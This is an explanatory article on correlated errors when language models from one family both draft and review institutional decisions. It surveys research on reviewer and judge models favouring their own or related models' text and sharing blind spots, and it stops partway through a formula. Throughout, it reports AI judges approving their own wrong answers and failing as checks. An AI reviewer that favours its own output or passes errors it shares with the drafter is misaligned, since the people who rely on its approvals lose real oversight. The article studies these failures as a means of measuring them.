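# Correlated errors when one AI model family both drafts and reviews institutional decisions

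## Why a second check can fail together with the first

Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems make on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Engineers have worried about them for decades, because a backup part protects an aircraft only if it works when the main part breaks. Some organisations now use large language models both to write shortlists, rules, computer code and safety reports and to check the results. If the checking model tends to go wrong where the writing model did, its approval is weaker evidence than it looks.

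Suppose an office decides 1,000 benefit claims a month. One model, the drafter, writes each decision. Another model, the reviewer (often called a "judge" in experiments), reads the claim and the draft, then approves or rejects the draft. Both belong to one model family, meaning they come from one developer's line and share training data, training methods or a common ancestor. The drafter gets 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer also reaches the wrong verdict on 100, sometimes by approving a bad draft and sometimes by rejecting a good one. The office mainly needs to know what share of the drafter's 100 mistakes the reviewer approves. This share is the reviewer's miss rate, and the two 10% error rates do not determine it.

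A third number does, the correlation between the two sets of errors:

P(both err) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the drafter and reviewer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they occur on exactly the same cases. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the amount by which the joint error rate exceeds p₁·p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

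With both rates at 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0, both systems err on 1% of claims, and ten wrong decisions leave the office with an approval attached. If ρ is 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, and 55 wrong decisions leave. The reviewer is no less accurate than before. It still errs on 100 claims, but more than half of those errors now sit on top of the drafter's, and the miss rate has gone from 10% to 55%. (The 0.5 is an illustration; the measured overlap between current models depends on the pair and the task.)

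### Favouring and shared blindness

Two quite different failures could lie behind those 55 decisions, and people often run them together.

One cause is favouring, in which the reviewer can detect a flaw and would flag it in an unrelated author's draft, but scores this draft higher because the text resembles its own output. Researchers call this self-preference when the same model wrote the text. Own-family preference is the broader term for the extra support a reviewer gives its model family's text beyond what its quality justifies. The size of this preference varies considerably between families.

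The other reason is that the two models can share a blind spot, a kind of mistake that the drafter makes and the reviewer fails to catch. If a model misreads the income threshold when it drafts, a closely related model may well misread it when it checks. The wrong draft will then match the reviewer's own answer, whatever the draft's style.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites measurements by Tsui on 14 open models. When checking their own answers, the models missed 64.5% of the errors on average, but they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why they missed them.

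In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high after adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that look plausible to every model. Because a model might simply respond to familiar phrasing, the researchers also withheld the wrong answer and had the model solve the question afresh. In 79.0% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one. It had no draft to favour, which suggests blindness to the error more than favouritism. The 79% figure can't be assumed to hold for benefit claims, but the same method would work there.

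One way to test whether a model favours its own text is to hold the quality of the text fixed and change its author. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using questions on which a judge model's own answer was worse than a rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model, then subtracted the support this substitute received from the support the judge had given its own answer. On one set of open-ended instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had given its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6%, of which 4.9 points remained after the subtraction. For Google's Gemma 2, 22.9 points remained of 43.5%. Much apparent favouring is therefore uncertainty, because a model that could not answer a question is also a poor judge of other answers to it.

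This swap test cannot detect a blind spot that the drafter and reviewer share, though. A reviewer that would accept the misread threshold from any author treats all authors alike, so it passes the test while the wrong decisions still go out. To find the blind spot, the office needs to give the reviewer cases where the right answer is already known and count the errors it misses.

The remedies differ for the same reason. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a judge's recognition of its own answer and its preference for it, in cases where the preference was harmful, and tests small rewordings as a remedy. Rewording may well disguise the author, but it does not correct the error in the income threshold.

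A reviewer needs different knowledge or different evidence to overcome a blind spot it shares with the drafter, and a fresh session with the same model provides neither. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two fresh-session reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while pairing one of its reviews with one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The study is small, and some of its records lack the raw model output. The mixed pair also did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the outside model, so the outside model may simply have been the better reviewer.

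### Cases that are hard for everyone

Even systems built by separate teams, with no shared code or training, generally do not fail independently, because cases differ in difficulty.

Two NASA researchers put this into mathematics before the first modern language model existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a whole population of programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each possible input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. Draw one program at random, and its chance of failure is the average of θ over all inputs. Draw two independently, and the chance that both fail on a given input is θ(x) multiplied by itself. Over all inputs this gives:

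P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance cannot be negative, so the joint failure rate is never less than the square of the average failure rate, which is what independence would predict. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee add that a low failure rate does not show independence, which depends on how evenly failures are spread across inputs.

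Suppose 900 of the office's claims are routine, with a 5% chance of error for any system, and 100 are awkward, with a 55% chance. The average error rate is still 10%. The drafter and reviewer both err on about two of the routine claims (900 × 0.05²) and about 30 of the awkward ones (100 × 0.55²). So roughly 32 wrong decisions get through instead of ten, and ρ is 0.25, even though nothing connects the two systems except that they face the same claims.

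The problem is likely to be worse when the drafter and reviewer come from one family, because the relevant population is narrower. Some claims will be hard for that family and easy for everyone else, and these add to the variance. If the reviewer instead comes from a different population with its own difficulty function, the joint failure rate is the average, across claims, of the drafter's θ times the reviewer's θ. This rate can fall to the independent figure, or even below it, if different claims are hard for the two.

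To estimate how much uneven difficulty reduces the benefit of voting, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution for θ, since they had no data on it. In their distribution, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the worst inputs cause one program in ten to fail. Five programs voting by majority then fail about a hundred times less often than a single program. If failures were independent, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough under independence. On any input where more than half the population of programs fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

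### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. Reliability calculations for the technique assumed that the versions would fail independently. The first rigorous test of that assumption was Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. By then the technique was already in use. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, for example, ran two programs side by side.

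The researchers had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that this entry test would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

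Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

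Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. All the shared faults found by then appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove random slips and leave common misconceptions behind. If so, after a draft has been through routine checks, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be ones that a similar reviewer misses.

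Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the technique's inventors, and three of his former students objected to the result. They said that the programming had been casual, the programs had been tested too little and the task was too small. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had found few identical ones. Almost five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. By then, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

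Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger statistical argument. They also claimed less than is often supposed. They concluded that independence failed for this one problem, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, though with less benefit than the theory predicted. Butler and Finelli later argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability aircraft need.

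Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, replaced the students with 23 AI models from several developers, which wrote programs from the original specification in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected by chance. The most common shared mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 inputs to 131. It removed failures peculiar to one program, including those of a program that was wrong on 10,469 inputs, but some groups still failed on 419 inputs because most of their members failed on them too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure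 Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found more joint failures than chance would produce, and more among programs from the same model than among programs from different models.

Every programmer, human or artificial, worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in it that explained their shared faults, but Ron and colleagues traced some of theirs to an unclear passage about angles in the same document. Shape of Code's author knows of no published study that isolates the effect of a shared specification. A drafter and reviewer that read the same badly worded policy manual may make the same mistakes even if different developers built them.

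### What an approval is worth

An approval is evidence that a draft is correct to the extent that reviewers are more likely to approve correct drafts than wrong ones. In the office, the odds that a draft is correct are 9 to 1 before review. An approval multiplies those odds by the chance that the reviewer approves a correct draft, divided by the chance that it approves a wrong one.

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong drafts approved, of 100 | Correct drafts approved, of 900 | Odds that an approved draft is correct |
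|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 81 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 855 | about 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 9 to 1 |

The reviewer is 90% accurate in every row. At a correlation of 1 its approval adds nothing, because it approves every draft, and an outside observer would see no disagreements. A reviewer's general accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to its value in this job. The office has to measure how often the reviewer misses the drafter's own errors, as Han insists, because a model can be excellent at catching random mistakes and poor at catching those of a model from its own family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a comparison of 37 models, likewise attributes the low gains from self-review and same-family review to reviewers accepting wrong answers.

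Asking for more approvals from the same model family helps less than one would expect. In Han's mathematical model, the errors that survive one review are disproportionately the ones that fool the reviewer, so each further review has harder errors to catch. In one of Han's worked examples, half the drafts are correct, a review lets through 30% of the errors on average, and the correlation between verdicts on a wrong draft is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, a draft with five approvals would be 99.8% likely to be correct. With the correlation, the likelihood is 95.3%, which makes such a draft about twenty times as likely to be wrong.

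There may also be a limit to how much repeated review can help. Suppose 30 of the office's 100 wrong decisions contain a mistake that no model in the family ever detects. Even if the reviewers never reject a correct draft and eventually catch the other 70 errors, the office still approves 30 wrong decisions along with 900 correct ones. That is 96.8% correct, and more reviews by the same family would not raise it.

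## Four model families judging one another's answers

Researchers have measured favouring by asking several models the same questions, having the same models judge the answers, and checking whether judges give extra support to answers from their own family. A judge that often picks its own family's answers may be biased, or that family may write better answers. The most obvious way to calculate the bias doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

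In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed that the obvious calculation can mislead badly and worked out a correction. They used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts from three public collections. For each prompt, a judge from each family compared all six possible pairs of answers twice, once in each order, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. Every judge scored every family's answers, a crossed design that lets researchers isolate the effect of each pairing of judge and answering family. No judge scored its own text, so any favouritism in the results was towards another model from the judge's family.

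A win earned an answer 1 point, a tie half a point and a loss nothing, and the researchers averaged each answer's score across the two orders. Judging each pair in both orders was essential because the judges picked whichever answer came first 77.8% of the time. On 55.4% of pairs, they named a different winner when the answers changed places, so each answer averaged half a point.

### Separating bias from ability

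Each comparison splits one point between two families, so a judge's average support for the four families must add up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, which left 1.380 for the other three families, or 0.460 each on average. The obvious measure of bias is the difference, 0.160. The Yi judge's difference is −0.004, which looks almost perfectly impartial.

But this measure depends only on how often a judge votes for its own family, and a good family deserves many votes. The support that family f receives from its own judge has two parts besides the 0.5 that an average family would get:

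own-judge support = 0.5 + b + γ

Here b is the strength of the family's answers according to all the judges, and γ (gamma) is the extra support that only its own judge gives. The obvious measure of bias equals 4/3 × (b + γ), so it mixes the two. In this experiment, strength dominated. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's ability with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into ratings, and the ratings correlated at 0.95 with the supposed bias scores. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

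Comparing different judges' scores for the same answers fixes this problem. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three, a difference of 0.076. Yi's answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and an average of 0.421 from the others, also a difference of 0.076. The strength b contributes equally to both scores in each subtraction, so it cancels, leaving 4/3 × γ.

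| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Bias score, judge held fixed | Bias score, answers held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Average | 0.551 | 0.483 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Both methods give the same average lift, 6.7 percentage points, because differences in strength among the four families cancel out. But the obvious measure gives the wrong lift for individual families. An organisation relying on it would have rejected Qwen as a reviewer and trusted Yi, although the two judges favoured their own families equally.

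The 95% confidence interval for the overall lift runs from 5.3 to 8.4 points. The lift remained when the researchers controlled for answer length and similar style. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points, although the separate lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the lift is much more certain than its size.

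As a check from outside the panel, two researchers with graduate training in language processing judged 400 pairs without knowing who wrote the answers, and they agreed with each other on 266. The team had excluded a third reader for careless work before calculating any bias. Adding the agreed verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. This is reassuring but not decisive, because two readers who disagree on a third of the pairs may well miss real differences in quality.

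### Why a relative's text might appeal

The leading explanation for the family effect is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can calculate how predictable a text is to a given judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of each answer. A typical token had a probability of about 0.50 when the answer came from the judge's own family and about 0.25 when it came from another. Judges also tended to support the answer that was more predictable to them. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

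Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. In this kind of statistical model, adding a variable can change another variable's coefficient even if the two are unrelated. Shared training could also make a related model's answers both more predictable and closer to what the judge rates highly, without the first causing the second. And predictable text may sometimes actually be better. Settling the question would require varying the predictability of answers while keeping their quality constant.

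Other evidence suggests that familiarity only partly explains why judges favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of texts that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the whole explanation, judges should not favour their own output within this group. On coding tasks they still did, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference. On health questions the ratio was 1.03, which fits the familiarity explanation much better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through the later stages of training and found that their writing became more predictable, while their preference for predictable writing as judges barely changed.

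### Poor judgment that looks like bias

The most serious objection to this research is that much of the apparent favouring comes from uncertainty on questions that are hard for the judge. Roytburg and colleagues measured this by applying their swap test, which replaces the judge's inferior answer with an equally poor one from elsewhere, to the methods of four earlier studies. In 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In some cases, the preference changed sign. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN news stories 49.2% support, but it gave other models' inferior summaries about 18 points more.

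The remaining 89.6% is the average share of the measured effect that the control explains, not the proportion of models or experiments that show no bias. About half of the individual results stayed statistically significant, and some were large. On a test of general knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had given its own wrong answers 62.0% support, and 19.3 points of that remained after the subtraction. For Llama 3.3, 23.3 of 65.4 points remained. Both are among the strongest judges in the study, so the objection is weakest for the models that an organisation would be most likely to choose.

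Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found a similar pattern on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were correct. On maths problems where exactly one of two answers was right, the largest Qwen model was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. This second figure matters more for the benefits office, whether the model is favouring its own answers or repeating the mistake it made in writing them.

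The swap test matches answers by whether they lose to the same rival, but two losing answers may not be equally persuasive. For open-ended tasks, other AI models decided which answers were inferior. The matching rule also allows the substitute answer to come from the judge's own model family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen text and the substitute comes from another Qwen model, the subtraction removes part of the family preference. The test is therefore good at isolating a judge's preference for its own output, but it may understate a preference for the family.

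The objection weakens some of the 6.7-point result. A judge that chose at random would give every family 0.5. Since the other judges gave Yi's weak answers only 0.421, a random Yi judge would appear to favour its own family by 7.9 points, slightly more than the 7.6 that Awuni and colleagues found. Something similar could happen with strong answers. The Qwen judge changed its verdict with the order of the answers on 42.1% of pairs, the lowest rate of the four, and it may have backed Qwen's strong answers more firmly because it was better at recognising that they were strong. None of the controls listed in the paper accounts for differences in how well judges separate good answers from bad.

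Gemma's result is much harder to explain this way. The other judges put Gemma's answers below average, at 0.459. Confusion would have pulled the Gemma judge's figure towards 0.5 but not past it, and the figure was 0.543, even though this judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, each of which counted as a draw. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which a judge was consistent, the overall lift rose to 21.1 points. They do not treat that as a better estimate, because the more consistent judges contribute far more of the remaining pairs, but if indecision had produced the whole effect, one would expect the lift to fall.

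### Human scores as the reference

An earlier study had already allowed for differences in sharpness. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had trained human raters score them for qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

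judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

Each judge has its own δ for how generous it is and its own β for how closely it follows human opinion. An inaccurate judge gets a low β, so the equation does not automatically treat its errors as favouritism. Different terms for the judge's own text and for text by other models in its family separate self-preference from the wider family effect.

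GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The smallest Llama model marked its own answers down, mainly for adding material that the source did not support. The biases were small, around 0.02 for self-preference on a scale from 0 to 1, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02, so a bias of that size could reverse their ranking.

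This method uses human scores as its baseline, so if AI judges score a certain style higher than people do, and models from their own family happen to write in it, the equation will count the difference as favouring. The researchers tested this for the length of answers and found almost no difference, but length is only one feature of style. They also replaced the human scores with those of AI judges from outside the family and got similar results.

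In later experiments, the size of a judge's preference for its own family, and sometimes its direction, varied with the models and the task. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, compared each judge's excess support for related models with that of six unrelated judges and with human labels, and found a positive difference for most pairs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made much the same comparison for three families and found no difference larger than 0.035 standard deviations. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. An organisation therefore can't correct its own reviewer's scores by subtracting the 6.7 points found in one experiment.

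### A taste that all the models share

If every judge overrates the same kind of text, comparing the judges won't reveal it, because subtracting their scores from one another removes the shared error along with the difference in quality.

There is good evidence for such a shared taste. In an experiment Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time.

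The five models also wrote the AI descriptions, so the data can show whether each favored its own over the other models'. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and calculated this premium as the average support models gave their own text minus the average support they gave other models' text. The same calculation produced 6.7 points in the four-family experiment. Here it produced 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

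To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned the labels that match judges to authors in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of the 120 arrangements, the premium was at least as large as the observed one. He then simulated the experiment with premiums of different sizes, and it detected a premium of 3.4 points 80% of the time and one of 5 points 97% of the time. So the data are strong evidence against a premium as large as 6.7 points in this setting, but they cannot distinguish a premium of 2 points from none.

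The results varied about four times as much between pairings of author and judge as random sampling of the choices would produce. Treating every choice as a separate piece of evidence ignores this variation and makes the premium look overwhelmingly significant, which reverses the conclusion. Because the number of pairings limits what the experiment can show, Żatuchin calculates that adding models would help much more than adding choices.

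It is tempting to set this result against the four-family experiment and ask which is right, but they asked different things.

In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, the models always chose between a person's text and a model's, so no model compared two AI texts. Both texts in each pair were based on the same facts. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same developer. Support between those two was slightly lower than expected, but one pair is almost no evidence about model families. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and that the answer affects his business. His calculations use public data, so others can check them.

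Żatuchin ran the same test on a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models each answered questions using two passages, one found by search and one written by an AI model. The result was very different: a model's own passage had an advantage of 14.8 points, and passages by a related model had a similar advantage. Żatuchin's explanation is that a model's own passage repeats claims the model already tends to make. The model may therefore favour the passage for its content, regardless of who wrote it, which would make the effect closer to a shared blind spot than to favouritism.

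### Hiding the author's name

An organisation could stop judges favouring models from their own family by removing names, if the favouritism depended on knowing who wrote each answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 real questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The answers were unnamed and shown in random order.

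Their main measure also holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author's own model

A positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight models had a positive score. Scores ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Confusion can't explain that gap, because a model ranking at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average.

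The researchers then repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the authors' names showing. The bias on those questions was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them, so hiding the names did not reduce it. The judges are probably responding to something in the text itself, such as its style, format or the kind of evidence it uses.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own, or as another model's, can bias the verdict in either direction. Removing names is easy and prevents this bias, but it doesn't make a reviewer independent of the drafter.

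In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers note that they cannot tell whether, say, Claude Sonnet favours Claude Opus. Their review by physicians was also incomplete, so the study measures disagreement between judges, and in some cases a model may have ranked its own answer highly because it was clinically better.

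The effect of a reviewer's bias also depends on whether an organisation asks it to rank drafts or score them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet gave them scores 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It would therefore favour its own draft when choosing among several, but might be the strictest reviewer available to an office that approves any draft above a fixed score. Most experiments on favouritism ask judges to compare answers, whereas most institutional reviewers have to approve or reject a single draft. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, is closer to this kind of review because its judges decide whether a response is unacceptable. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were somewhat less likely to rate a response from their own family unacceptable.

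### Different brands with shared training

Buying the drafter and reviewer from different companies may not prevent correlated errors, because developers often train one model on text generated by another.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how a model judges other models trained on text it wrote. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B. The three copies, or "students", differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged the students' answers to new questions.

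The researchers' leakage score is the percentage by which a teacher's support for its own student exceeds the two teachers' average support for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two teachers' average support for a student was 50%, this score would mean roughly 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other. The score was similar, 27.9%, for students built on a Qwen model. Between GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both kinds of student, so leakage does not happen with every pair of teachers.

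Leakage can also pass through an intermediate model. In another test, a student model wrote new training material, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Mistral on it. The fresh copy had never seen the original teacher's text, but the leakage score was still between 19% and 22%. Students gained much less when the judge was a relative of their teacher rather than the teacher itself. The score was 8.9% with a closely related model from the teacher's developer and 2.8% with an older, more distant relative.

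Leakage was strongest when the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers. It fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and disappeared when the teacher's answers served only as examples in the prompt. Mixing in text from people or other models reduced leakage in proportion to the amount added, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

The teachers were no better than chance at recognising their own students' work, so asking a reviewer whether it recognises the author's work would not reveal the connection. A small text classifier trained for the task identified the right student among three 82.4% of the time. The traces seem to be largely in style and format. Rewriting answers to remove the teacher's style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing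 did not help, but correcting the judge's scores with held-out examples cut the bias from 17.8 points to 7.3.

The leakage score compares two AI judges with each other, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth. It does show that brand names are an unreliable guide to whether models are independent, and most developers do not disclose enough about their training data for customers to judge this any better. An organisation can also create the problem itself. If the benefits office trains a small, cheap model on a large model's past decisions and then asks the large model to check the small one's drafts, the two are not independent, even if different companies supply them.

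## Mistakes that models from different companies share

When one company trains its model on text from another company's model, the two models may make the same mistakes. But models with no known connection also tend to make the same mistakes. If this tendency is strong, an office that replaces its reviewer with a rival company's model may gain little. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, because researchers already know the right answers.

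### Choosing the same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards that test many models on the same multiple-choice questions. The data from Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

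For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The HELM models matched 60% of the time. Nearly every pair on HELM, and every pair on Hugging Face, matched more often than they would by chance.

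These figures are not miss rates. Suppose a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the draft. It approves a mistake only if it also goes wrong, and in the same way:

miss rate = P(reviewer wrong, given drafter wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

The study measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If a reviewer errs on half of the drafter's mistakes and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it approves 30% of the drafter's mistakes. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing a claim, two wrong decisions always match, so the reviewer approves every decision that both models get wrong.

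Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to find which pairs matched most often. The last two columns of the table below show the extra agreement, in percentage points, associated with each feature when the others stay the same.

| Leaderboard | Agreement by chance | Average agreement | Same company | Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 33.3% | 60% | +2.2 | +13.6 |
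| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | +6.6 | +5.0 |

On HELM, the models' accuracy mattered much more than which company made them. Two strong models from rival companies were more likely to share a wrong answer than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, relatedness between models mattered more, because a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. Many models on that site are modified copies of someone else's, so those that share an architecture often derive from the same original.

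Some pairs of models agreed much more often than the company averages. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and these shared errors covered about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A customer using one to check the other would have had almost no protection against those errors.

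It is not clear why accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. They may no longer make the careless mistakes that differ from model to model, so that those left are misconceptions common in the text they all learn from. The researchers also point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and these may attract any well-informed model. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the true answer and the study will record a shared mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer.

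The third dataset was closer to institutional work. Twenty models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers scored 450 of the pairings by hand. They defined a model's error as its score minus the human score. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. This is weaker evidence than the exam results, because both models' errors are measured against the same human score. If the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, both models would appear to have overrated it.

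### Marking with a faulty answer key

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. They chose the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked another model right whenever it gave the judge's answer. The judge never read the other model's text, so any distortion had to come from the answers themselves and not from a preference for a familiar style.

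The judge marks a model's wrong answer as correct when both make the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when the judge itself is mistaken. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of questions and a weaker model on 70%. Both are right on 65%, both are wrong on 10%, and only the weaker model is right on 5%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will estimate the weaker model's accuracy at 65 + 6 = 71%. If they are closely related and match on 97% of those questions, the estimate will be 74.7%.

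In the leaderboard results, models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If an office's drafting model is more capable than its reviewing model, the reviewer may therefore reject good decisions as well as approve mistakes that both models share.

### Subtracting the agreement that accuracy explains

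Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, answering questions with m options, the chance agreement is:

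p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

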